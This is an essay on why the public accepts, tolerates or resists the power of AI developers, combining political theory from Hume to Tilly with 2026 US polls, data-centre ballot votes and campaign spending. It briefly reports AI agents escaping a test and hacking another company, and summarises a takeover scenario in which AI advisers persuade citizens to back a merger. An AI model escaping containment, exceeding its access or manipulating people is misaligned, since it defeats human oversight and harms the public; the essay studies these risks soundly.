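# Why the public accepts, tolerates or resists the concentrated power of AI developers

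## What counts as acceptance, and what power AI developers hold

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems and control access to them. There are few of them, and their decisions affect many people, including people who have never used their products. Power is concentrated when a small group can shape the lives of many people who have no effective way to check it. Some observers think AI developers already hold such power, and others think they may come to hold it.

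Political writers have long asked whether and why the public accepts the power of kings and states, and the same question applies to AI developers. Acceptance here means only that people do not resist. They may approve of the power, benefit from it or see no way to avoid it. In 2026 it is hard to tell how much each reason contributes, because heavy use of AI coexists with widespread disapproval.

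### Why the few need the many

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought nothing in human affairs more surprising than how easily a few people govern many. Subjects outnumber rulers, so "Force is always on the side of the governed", and rulers must rely on opinion instead. Hume thought this was true of despots as well as free governments. A sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who did the driving, as men with opinions of their own.

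Hume concluded that fear can add to a ruler's authority but cannot create it. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by himself, so anyone who fears him from a distance expects others to carry out his orders, and those people need some reason to do so. Hume treated the hope of personal favours in the same way. He thought both fear and hope depend on two kinds of opinion. Opinion of interest is the sense that a government brings general advantage, and that no other government that could easily be established would do better. Opinion of right is the belief that people are entitled to the power or property they hold. Hume also allowed that a ruler's power may rest on what each subject supposes the others think, so it can outlast their private support.

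About two centuries earlier, a young French law student, Étienne de La Boétie, had made a similar argument more angrily in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. The tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, he wrote, and his spies and soldiers come from the people he oppresses. The people need not even fight him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." Yet few nations free themselves this way, and La Boétie put much of the blame on habit. The first generation submits to force, but their children serve willingly because they have known nothing else.

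This account is incomplete, because although a whole nation that stops obeying is free at once, one person who stops alone is likely to end up in prison. How risky refusal seems to a subject therefore depends on what they expect others to do. Hume's remark about the supposed opinion of others partly addresses this.

AI developers depend on other people in the way both writers described, even though they command no soldiers. Customers and investors supply their money, employees build their models, and courts and legislatures give them their property rights. All of these groups could, in principle, stop cooperating.

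### Approval, exchange and acquiescence

The fact that people obey a power does not show why they obey it. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) warned against assuming that everyone who submits to a power believes it is legitimate. Some people feign loyalty opportunistically, some comply out of material self-interest, and some submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative.

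Three kinds of acceptance follow from this. Approval is the judgement that an arrangement is good or right. Exchange is going along with an arrangement in return for a benefit. Acquiescence is going along with an arrangement one does not approve of, typically because leaving it or fighting it would be too hard. The last two overlap, since a person can take a benefit and resent the terms. In practice, the three differ in what would end them. Approval ends when people change their minds about the arrangement, exchange when the benefit stops, and acquiescence when a tolerable alternative appears.

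A bookkeeper might use a chatbot every working day and be unwilling to give it up, yet tell a pollster that the company behind it has far too much influence and vote for a candidate who promises to break the company up. Judged by her usage, she is a loyal customer, but judged by her poll answer and her vote, she is an opponent. These are consistent because they measure different things. Her usage reflects what the product is worth to her at its price, given the alternatives. Her poll answer reflects her judgement of the arrangement as a whole. Her vote also depends on whether she feels strongly enough to act on that judgement and whether any candidate has given her the chance. A neighbour who never uses AI and has no objection to the company would show the opposite pattern.

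We cannot infer approval from a large number of users alone or predict resistance from a hostile poll alone. Researchers who study governments face the same difficulty. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) calls a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, makes and enforces decisions fairly, and delivers goods and services. Across history and countries, people more readily obey the laws and go along with the policies of more trustworthy governments. But Levi writes that it is much less clear whether people also come to think these governments legitimate.

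### Legitimacy as a belief

Legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders rightfully have and use it. The definition goes back to Weber, who thought that custom, affection and material advantage were not a reliable enough basis for rule, even together, and that rulers in every system of authority therefore try to cultivate a belief in their right to command.

Weber sorted these beliefs by their grounds. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long-standing custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet or a war leader, and tends to fade when the leader stops bringing success. His example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance for floods and droughts and might have to abdicate. Legal authority rests on rules. People obey an official because the rules gave him the office, and only within the limits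 of that office. These are pure types, and Weber expected real cases to mix them. Weber (1919) added in *Politics as a Vocation* that fear of the ruler and hope of reward also strongly influence whether people obey.

AI developers are young companies with no tradition to support their power, so they lack the antiquity that Hume thought always produces an opinion of right. A few founders have devoted admirers, but the companies' claim to power is mostly legal, because they own their models and people sign contracts to use them.

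The British political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only a belief, he argued, then the powerful can manufacture it, and the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 would have to count as a failure of public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. In British elections, for example, voters' ideas about what an election is for had not changed, but the distribution of seats had drifted away from the distribution of votes. On his account, the system was losing legitimacy before people publicly acknowledged it.

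He proposed three tests, each a matter of degree:

- The holders of power acquire it and use it according to established rules. A breach is illegitimacy.
- Beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share can justify those rules. Where they cannot, there is a legitimacy deficit.
- Subordinates express consent through public acts, such as voting, swearing allegiance or entering into a contract. When they withdraw it, the result is delegitimation.

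A defender of Weber can answer that beliefs have grounds and that researchers can study them. Beetham had some sympathy with that reply. The dispute matters most for which evidence researchers use. A researcher who follows Weber will run opinion surveys, whereas Beetham thought it a mistake to ask people whether they believe a power is legitimate, and looked instead at the law, a society's established values and public acts. According to *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a guide from the governance and development research service GSDRC, his emphasis on consent means that perceptions and actions have to be assessed together. That seems right for AI developers. The definition of legitimacy as a belief is worth keeping because surveys can measure the belief, and the three tests help show whether it has any grounds.

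An AI developer meets some of the tests better than others. A lawfully founded company that sells its services under contract broadly passes the first, though passing means less where legislators have written few rules to break. The second is harder to pass. Most people in market economies accept that a company may run its own product, but they may not share any belief that would entitle it to set the terms on which millions of people get information. The remaining test is consent. Clicking "I agree" forms a contract, and Beetham held that such acts bind people whatever their motives, but also that a society's conventions decide what counts as consent. By ordinary convention, a subscriber agrees to the terms of service but not to the company's place in society, and people who do not subscribe have agreed to neither.

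A power is morally legitimate when it is justified by principles that stand up to reasoned criticism, whatever the people subject to it think. People may accept a power that lacks this justification. Beetham observed that a scholar who regards all religious belief as unfounded still has to understand the legitimacy of Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. A population may also reject an arrangement that is fair.

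### What developers control in 2026

Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs borrow from him in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where they describe power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, including over the resistance of others. Weber used "authority" more narrowly. A monopolist who can dictate the terms of a sale, or a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel, has power but not yet authority. The bank acquires authority if it issues orders, supervises their execution, and can expect the other banks to obey whatever the orders contain. Weber admitted that the boundary between the two is gradual in real cases.

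By this standard, AI developers mostly have the monopolist's kind of power, or something weaker, since they compete with each other. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) draws the line elsewhere, arguing that AI systems already govern because they rank speech, filter applicants and withhold information. He uses the belief definition of legitimacy and attributes it to Beetham, who argued against it. His disagreement with Weber over what counts as governing matters because people seldom ask what right a shop has to set its prices, but they do ask what right someone has to rule them. Abiri expects the public to question AI developers' right to rule, just as users disputed social media companies' right to set the rules even as their services widened access to speech. His case rests on this analogy, which is reasonable but does not show how many people see a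 chatbot's maker as ruling them.

The developers' most obvious power is control over access. A developer decides who may use its strongest model, at what price, and with which functions switched off. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, notes in its study *Extreme power concentration* that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. It expects access to the best systems to narrow if they become more dangerous or if competition weakens. Withholding a dangerous model is awkward for critics of the companies, because the developer may be acting responsibly while also deciding alone who gets the capability.

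Developers also write the rules that models follow. Some set out principles in a document called a constitution and train the model to act on them, and filters then block certain requests. Abiri points out that private companies make these choices in advance, and that the choices shape what people across the world can say and find out. This power looks more like government than any other that developers hold. The same rule applies to every user at once, no user can bargain over it, and the company can change it without asking a legislature.

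A third power is control over how fast new models are released. Each developer chooses when to release its own, but under pressure from rivals, so no single company fully controls the pace. Schools, employers and regulators have even less control, and have to adapt to the developers' timetable.

All of this depends on computing hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies are mainly the developers' suppliers, although Google is also a developer. Scarce hardware protects the leading companies by keeping new competitors out. It also gives chipmakers, cloud companies and the governments that regulate them power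 over any developer that has to buy or rent computing capacity.

User numbers and revenue are harder to interpret as power. Both measure reach, and a subscription is primarily evidence of an exchange. They bring power indirectly, because revenue pays for the next round of computing capacity and a government will hesitate to restrict a product that millions of voters rely on at work. Even so, according to 80,000 Hours, no company of any kind earns as much as 1% of world GDP, while the largest national economy accounts for up to a quarter of it.

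The same study counts over two billion people living in electoral democracies and notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. Inside the companies, executives still need boards and senior colleagues to go along with them. AI developers therefore now have a lot of power in particular areas, above all over access and model rules, but courts, governments, suppliers and competitors can still resist it.

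### The case of a lead that nobody can check

The situation would be different if one project got so far ahead that none of these could restrain it. Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. No developer meets all three conditions today.

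80,000 Hours worries most directly about a route to concentrated power that begins with AI systems that can do AI research. Better systems would speed up the research, which would produce better systems, and the first project to start this loop might get far ahead of everyone else. The study illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI, which gains three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's software. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger. The advisers are mostly less advanced versions of the merging companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the nation.

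People in this story accept the arrangement, and many might sincerely call it legitimate. Beetham's objection applies most clearly here, because the powerful have produced the belief that the arrangement is legitimate.

80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power may never become so concentrated: the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research might stall and let other companies catch up, cheaper methods might increase the number of leading companies, or competition might keep strong models available to ordinary people. Nobody can yet settle these arguments by observation.

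Evidence from surveys, purchases, votes, protests and complaints procedures concerns the companies as they are in 2026, as does the comparison with chartered trading companies that once ruled territory. The hypothetical case covers claims that a single project would become a government in all but name, that it would hand out enormous wealth or protect everyone from its rivals, and that its leaders could manage without the soldiers, officials and taxpayers on whom rulers have always depended. The history of early states is loosely relevant to both. Findings about the present do not apply to the hypothetical case without further argument, because the people studied can still cancel a subscription, change jobs or vote for a candidate who wants to break up the company.

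## What the public accepts and rejects in 2026

More Americans use AI than in early 2025, but most Americans tell pollsters that it is bad for society. In November 2026, voters in nearly every place with a data-centre question on the ballot chose to limit data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. These findings all come from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and are a poor guide to how people in other countries regard the same companies.

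### How many people use AI

The research organisation NORC asked American adults how often they use AI for personal activities. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who use it daily rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, when NORC interviewed 1,090 people. The share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work grew at a similar rate, from 15% to 23%.

Growth since then is less certain. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, a June 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, 18% used AI every day, up from 11% a year earlier, but 32% never used it, about the same as before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a fall in use. The centre surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19, and most of them took part both times. The share who used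 AI almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. These changes are probably not sampling noise, though people may use AI less in summer, when many students and workers are on holiday.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had ever used AI and 23% used it regularly. In a July YouGov poll described in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), 72% had used it in the past three months. The Annenberg figure, 79%, is the highest even though it covers only one month, perhaps because Annenberg asked how often people "use or interact with" AI, which may include anyone who has read an automatic summary above their search results. It seems safe to say that most American adults have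 used AI and that roughly one in five use it daily or nearly so.

Many of these users do not trust AI. In YouGov's February poll, 58% of Americans trusted it not much or not at all. Since 63% and 58% add up to 121%, at least 21% of Americans must have both used AI and distrusted it.

### What people say about AI

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll that ABC ran with The Washington Post and Ipsos, using Ipsos' standing panel of respondents. In the poll, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good. 17% called it extremely bad for society, and only 2% called it extremely good. Asked about themselves, 50% said AI is good for them and 49% said it is bad.

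Overall, 57% of people called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally. These shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% must have given both answers, and as many as 50% could have. The totals therefore do not show that most people think AI harms everyone but themselves. The party figures suggest that many people gave the same answer to both questions. Democrats leaned towards "bad" on both (63% for society, 55% for themselves), while Republicans leaned towards "good" on both (51% and 57%).

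The 57% also depends on how few people took a middle position. In another poll, Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults online for Reuters over four days ending on September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or did not answer. In June and July, Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years and offered "equal" as an answer. 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix. So about four in ten Americans choose a negative answer even when they can avoid taking sides, and many of the others lean that way when pressed. Critics outnumber supporters in all three polls, but a large part of the public has no firm view.

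Opinion is clearer on how developers should behave. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. In an Associated Press and NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. People could give all of these answers and still accept the same few companies building AI, provided they did it more slowly and under stricter rules.

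The Reuters poll followed OpenAI's disclosure over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. Among respondents, 69% had followed the news that major developers were calling for a slowdown. Even so, the share who called AI's impact negative had risen only from 36% in August to 39%, a change within the poll's margin of error.

Views of AI differ by party, though less than views on many other American issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The developers' reputations have become more partisan. In an annual survey of company reputations described by Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

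### Users compared with non-users

The Annenberg survey breaks down each answer by how often people used AI in the past month, so unlike national totals, it can show whether the people who use AI are also the people who object to it. Light users had used it between once and a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The figures below come from June and July, when the survey sampled 1,320 adults. The margin of error is about 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each group.

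| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a positive impact on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will have a negative impact on personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
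| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy AI users are more hopeful about the country and much more hopeful about education, but they are no less worried about jobs or privacy, and nearly two-thirds of them want more regulation. This is roughly what one would expect if people used AI for its benefits without approving of everything that came with it. It is the best reason in the American data not to treat a large user base as a sign of approval.

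The table does not show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who already dislike it avoid using it. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in spring 2026, has the same limitation. Heavier users worried less about AI, but David Brancaccio, who discussed the results in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, could not tell from the data whether familiarity increases trust or whether enthusiasts were optimistic to begin with.

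The surveys also differ on data centres. In the Fox News poll, 54% of voters who used AI at least weekly favoured building them, whereas only 17% of Annenberg's heavy users supported one in their area. Annenberg let people answer "neither", but counting every neutral heavy user as a supporter would raise its figure to only 40%. Fox interviewed registered voters and Annenberg all adults, and small groups give noisy results, so it remains unclear whether using AI makes people more willing to live near data centres.

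### The votes on data centres

Opposition to data centres was growing well before the November elections. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 49% of respondents opposed new ones in their area. By June and July, 61% did, and support had fallen from 21% to 14%. Most respondents took both surveys, so a change in who answered cannot explain much of the shift.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Newsweek). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a rule requiring public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects. Javaid (2026),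 in *From data centers to abortion* (NPR), described a small North Dakota town as the only place that approved data centres, but the Harwood vote was only about the hearings rule. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites another tracker that counted 45 measures, so totals vary with what each tracker includes.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that this tally leaves out important context, correctly noting that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they differed in kind. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that 11 of the Ohio measures were bans, which passed with about 73% of the vote on average. Many others were much milder. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes limits only on sites drawing more than 25 megawatts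 of power, or limits that last only 180 days. The places that voted were also not a random sample. In Ohio, a statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities write their measures.

The 41 votes were concentrated in Ohio, so the 40 wins do not measure national opinion. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which draws on interviews with thousands of voters, reports that big majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data centre in their community.

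Many of the voters' reasons concerned the data centres themselves. In WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Isabel Nissley reports that people feared rising electricity bills and worried about noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret. People could have the same worries about other industrial sites, such as an aluminium smelter. Some campaigners, though, saw the companies as the opponent. Barry Blankenship, who led the resistance in Trenton, Ohio, said the result showed that "we can beat money and we can beat big tech". Opinions about AI also played a part. In the CBS poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

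Even a vote against the companies in this sense leaves most of their power intact. A local ban does not affect who may use a model, what rules the model follows or when the next one comes out. It can make computing capacity scarcer and more expensive. But projects in Ohio that already have permits will largely go ahead, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. Voters also had no chance to choose who should control AI. Someone who wants a public agency to run the most capable models would need data centres too.

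### Candidates and campaign money

Polls about the congressional elections seem to disagree on how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and CBS also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half. But Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI came last, at 1%, when his firm asked what drove people's vote. Cato cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of eleven.

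The results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter who thinks the cost of living, corruption and data centres all matter a great deal counts towards NBC's 56%. If she could name only one, she would probably name the cost of living. The CBS results show that a major concern may do little to change a vote. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

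Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election. According to Buchanan, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So people who would not choose a candidate because of AI may still welcome restrictions on AI companies once a politician proposes them. This is better evidence about attitudes to AI developers than the data-centre votes, because the question covered the companies as well as their buildings. However, the result does not separate the two.

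White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the elections, and that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. These losses are easy to misread because most of the money probably came from crypto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts the spending of one crypto committee, Fairshake, at $166 million.

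The AI committees on their own had a more mixed record. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has backing from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of them ran in safe seats, so their results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including legislators who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

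People with large stakes in AI therefore paid for both sides of the argument about regulation. A victory for Public First shows that a candidate who favours oversight can win, but it is weak evidence that voters reject AI developers, because an AI developer helped to fund Public First.

Some Democrats did campaign directly against the industry. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) credit Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas with using voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republicans. In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from the network around Leading the Future. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same election, and a national swing of that size would have helped even candidates who never mentioned AI.

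### Polls that ask about power

Few pollsters ask whether AI developers have too much power. A YouGov poll of 1,275 adults, conducted from July 6 to 13 and reported by Axios, comes close. In it, 71% said tech companies have too much power and 2% said too little, while 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against them and 3% were opposed. The Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology firms, paid for the poll, and its members stand to gain if the government restrains their larger rivals. The question was also about "Big Tech", a phrase that brings Google, Amazon and Meta to mind more readily than OpenAI or Anthropic. Some respondents may have been thinking of their personal data, since 90% were concerned about how large corporations collect and use it.

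Napolitan News Service (2025) asked more directly about the makers of AI. In its online survey of 1,000 registered voters in July 2025, 59% thought AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. However, someone could believe this without minding it.

Other questions combine power with something else. The Fox News poll asked whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. In June 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% big government, whereas in 2019 big government led by 58% to 35%. Chris Anderson, one of the pollsters, thinks voters now worry that companies outside public accountability have too much power. He may be right, but falling concern about government would produce the same shift. In the same poll, 79% said they control technology rather than being controlled by it, the same share as nearly thirty years ago.

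In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters who believe nobody could control such a system presumably object to anyone building it, company or government, so their answers don't show who they think should be in charge.

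Trust in technology companies varies with what they are trusted to do. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March, 47% trusted them at least somewhat to use technology responsibly and 46% did not. More people trusted banks (67%) and the military (58%). In the Little Tech Association's poll, fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI. The sponsor's choice of questions may explain some of that difference. But managing AI on everyone's behalf is also a much bigger responsibility than using technology well, and people may reasonably trust a company with only the latter.

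No other institution has broad public support to manage AI either. In the Little Tech Association's poll, nearly half of respondents trusted none of the institutions listed to do so, including Congress, the Trump administration and small businesses. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% the states, and 33% were not sure. People may go along with AI developers partly because they see no better replacement, as in Hume's opinion of interest, but none of the pollsters asked them to compare the companies with a specific alternative.

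## How people came to accept rule by early states

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, the American anthropologist Carneiro (1970) defined a state as an independent political unit that covers many communities and has a central government able to collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws. He dated the first one to around 4000 BC. Before then, people had lived in bands and villages that ran their own affairs. Scholars still disagree about why people began to obey states.

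Explanations of how early states arose fall into two broad groups, which *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) calls cooperative and extractive. On a cooperative theory, people needed something that only a government could organise, such as peace or a canal. On an extractive theory, a few people wanted to take what others produced, and used government to do it. A state with cooperative origins doesn't always keep its subjects' acceptance by giving them something in exchange, and a state with extractive origins doesn't always rely on mere acquiescence. An official whom farmers appointed to look after a canal may start to rob them, and a robber may supply something his victims value.

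### A covenant for safety

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known cooperative account in *Leviathan* (1651). He asked how people would live with no common power over them. He thought they are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. They fight over goods and reputation, and because they cannot trust each other. Even a peaceful man has a reason to attack his neighbour first if he suspects that the neighbour may attack him for the same reason. Nobody plants a field that someone else will harvest, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

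Hobbes' solution was a covenant in which each person agrees with every other to give up the right to govern himself and to authorise one man or one assembly to act for them all, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign is not a party to the agreement, so his subjects cannot accuse him of breaking it. In return they get safety, and Hobbes held that their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

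Hobbes also thought a conqueror could gain consent to rule by sparing the people he had defeated in return for their promise to obey him. He thought this promise bound them as firmly as the covenant bound people who had chosen their sovereign, since those people had also acted out of fear, in their case of each other. He accepted the awkward implication that even a promise to pay a robber a ransom is binding where no law forbids it. On this view, almost any government that people obey has their consent, even if they hate it.

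Carneiro dismissed the social contract as a historical curiosity, because no human group ever signed one. The American economist Olson (1993) explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why we should not expect to find one. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit of peace, and its behaviour affects what the others do, so the band can keep order by agreement. In a society of a million, someone who works to establish order makes all of the effort herself but gets about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone has a reason to help, even though everyone would be better off with a peaceful order.

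Hobbes was explaining why subjects ought to obey, and he never claimed that the whole world had once lived without government. His argument therefore leaves open how people first came to obey.

### The bandit who stays

Olson found his own answer while reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most of Feng's subjects apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he stole from them every year and the bandits moved on.

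Suppose, for illustration, that a district produces 100 units of output a year when untaxed, and that people work less the more a ruler takes. At a tax rate of t, output is 100(1 − t) and the ruler's revenue is 100t(1 − t). Revenue is zero if he takes nothing, and also if he takes everything, because then nobody works. It rises with the tax rate until its slope, 100(1 − 2t), reaches zero at a rate of 50%, and falls after that.

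| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A roving bandit who surprises a district takes the whole harvest of 100 units. The next year people expect him back and plant nothing, so he finds nothing to take. A stationary bandit, Olson's name for a ruler who stays in one place and taxes it regularly, takes 25 units every year and by the fifth year has collected more than the roving bandit did. His subjects keep 25 units a year instead of nothing. He also gains by stopping other thieves, because he cannot tax what they steal.

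The ruler will provide other public goods too, though fewer than his subjects would like. If he takes half of all income, he collects half of what a new canal adds to it. A canal that costs him 10 and raises output by 15 would benefit the district overall, but he would collect only 7.5, so he will not build it. If it raises output by 30, he would collect 15, so he will build it. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

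The ruler's restraint depends on whether he expects to stay in power. Once his subjects have produced their 50, he could seize all of it instead of half. He would gain 25 now and lose 25 in every later year that he remained in power. If his chance of surviving each year in power is worse than even, the expected future losses add up to less than the 25 he gains now. Olson thought this explained why so many monarchs confiscated property, debased the coinage and refused to pay their debts. A king's subjects therefore have a selfish reason to wish him a long life, and to welcome an heir even if he isn't especially talented.

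A ruling group that also earns its living in the district will tax it less. If the people who set the tax also earned a third of everything left after tax, their best rate would fall from 50% to 25%, because a higher tax would reduce their own earnings. Olson used similar reasoning to argue that a self-interested majority would take less for itself than a self-interested king.

The subjects of a stationary bandit need not approve of him. They prefer the 50% row of the table to the 100% row, and armed men prevent them from choosing any other. If a 20% tax were enough to pay for order, the ruler would be leaving them with 39 units less each year than they could have had. A peasant could understand all this and prefer Feng to White Wolf, yet still loathe Feng. Olson wrote that the warlords "had no claim to legitimacy". The arrangement resembles an exchange, since the subjects do get protection,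 but they cannot refuse it.

People's failure to rebel does not show that they approve of their ruler. A rebel risks his life for a benefit he will share with everyone else. This problem prevents a large population from overthrowing a government, just as it prevents one from founding a government by agreement. Olson thought this was why resolute autocrats, from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, could survive while making their peoples suffer terribly.

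Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counter-examples. Olson himself wrote that most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and he called his assumption of rational self-interest a caricature. But he thought they would maximise revenue first to pursue these aims. The objection is strongest for a ruler who would sacrifice revenue, and the people who produce it, for some other goal, and the table does not show how such a ruler would behave.

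### When the protector is also the danger

Olson's bandit protects his subjects from other bandits. The American sociologist Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, questioned where the danger came from. He called someone who protects people from a danger he does not control a legitimate protector, and someone who produces both the danger and the protection a racketeer. In his account, a government runs a protection racket to the extent that it protects people from imaginary threats or threats its own actions caused.

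Tilly's examples come from Europe over the past few centuries, when rulers and criminals were often hard to tell apart. Kings commissioned privateers and hired former bandits to raid their enemies. They expected soldiers to feed themselves by robbing civilians, and when a war ended, many soldiers kept robbing them without royal permission. Villagers might then pay taxes to a king for protection against men he had recently armed.

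People can still gain from a racket. Tilly took an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince can keep out enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute, and others have called it extortion. One of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds of the tax and gets safe access to world markets, while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access. Although the prince overcharges him, the merchant is 5 pounds better off than his rivals and might well support the prince sincerely.

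Lane treated taxpayers as customers, arguing that they could always refuse to pay and take the consequences. Tilly thought this dismissed the obvious objection that the sale was forced. He was surely right, because whether protection is worth its price depends on what would happen to someone who did not buy it, and the state, as the seller, decides what would happen.

Tilly thought that rulers needed more than force. A king who ruled more than a small city-state could not control everyone with soldiers or pay for enough officials to reach every subject. He needed landlords and other local notables, who were also his most dangerous rivals. European monarchs demolished the notables' castles and disbanded their private armies, but also bought them off with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, so that their fortunes depended on the regime's survival. This put the notables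 in much the same position as the mamluks in Hume's Egypt.

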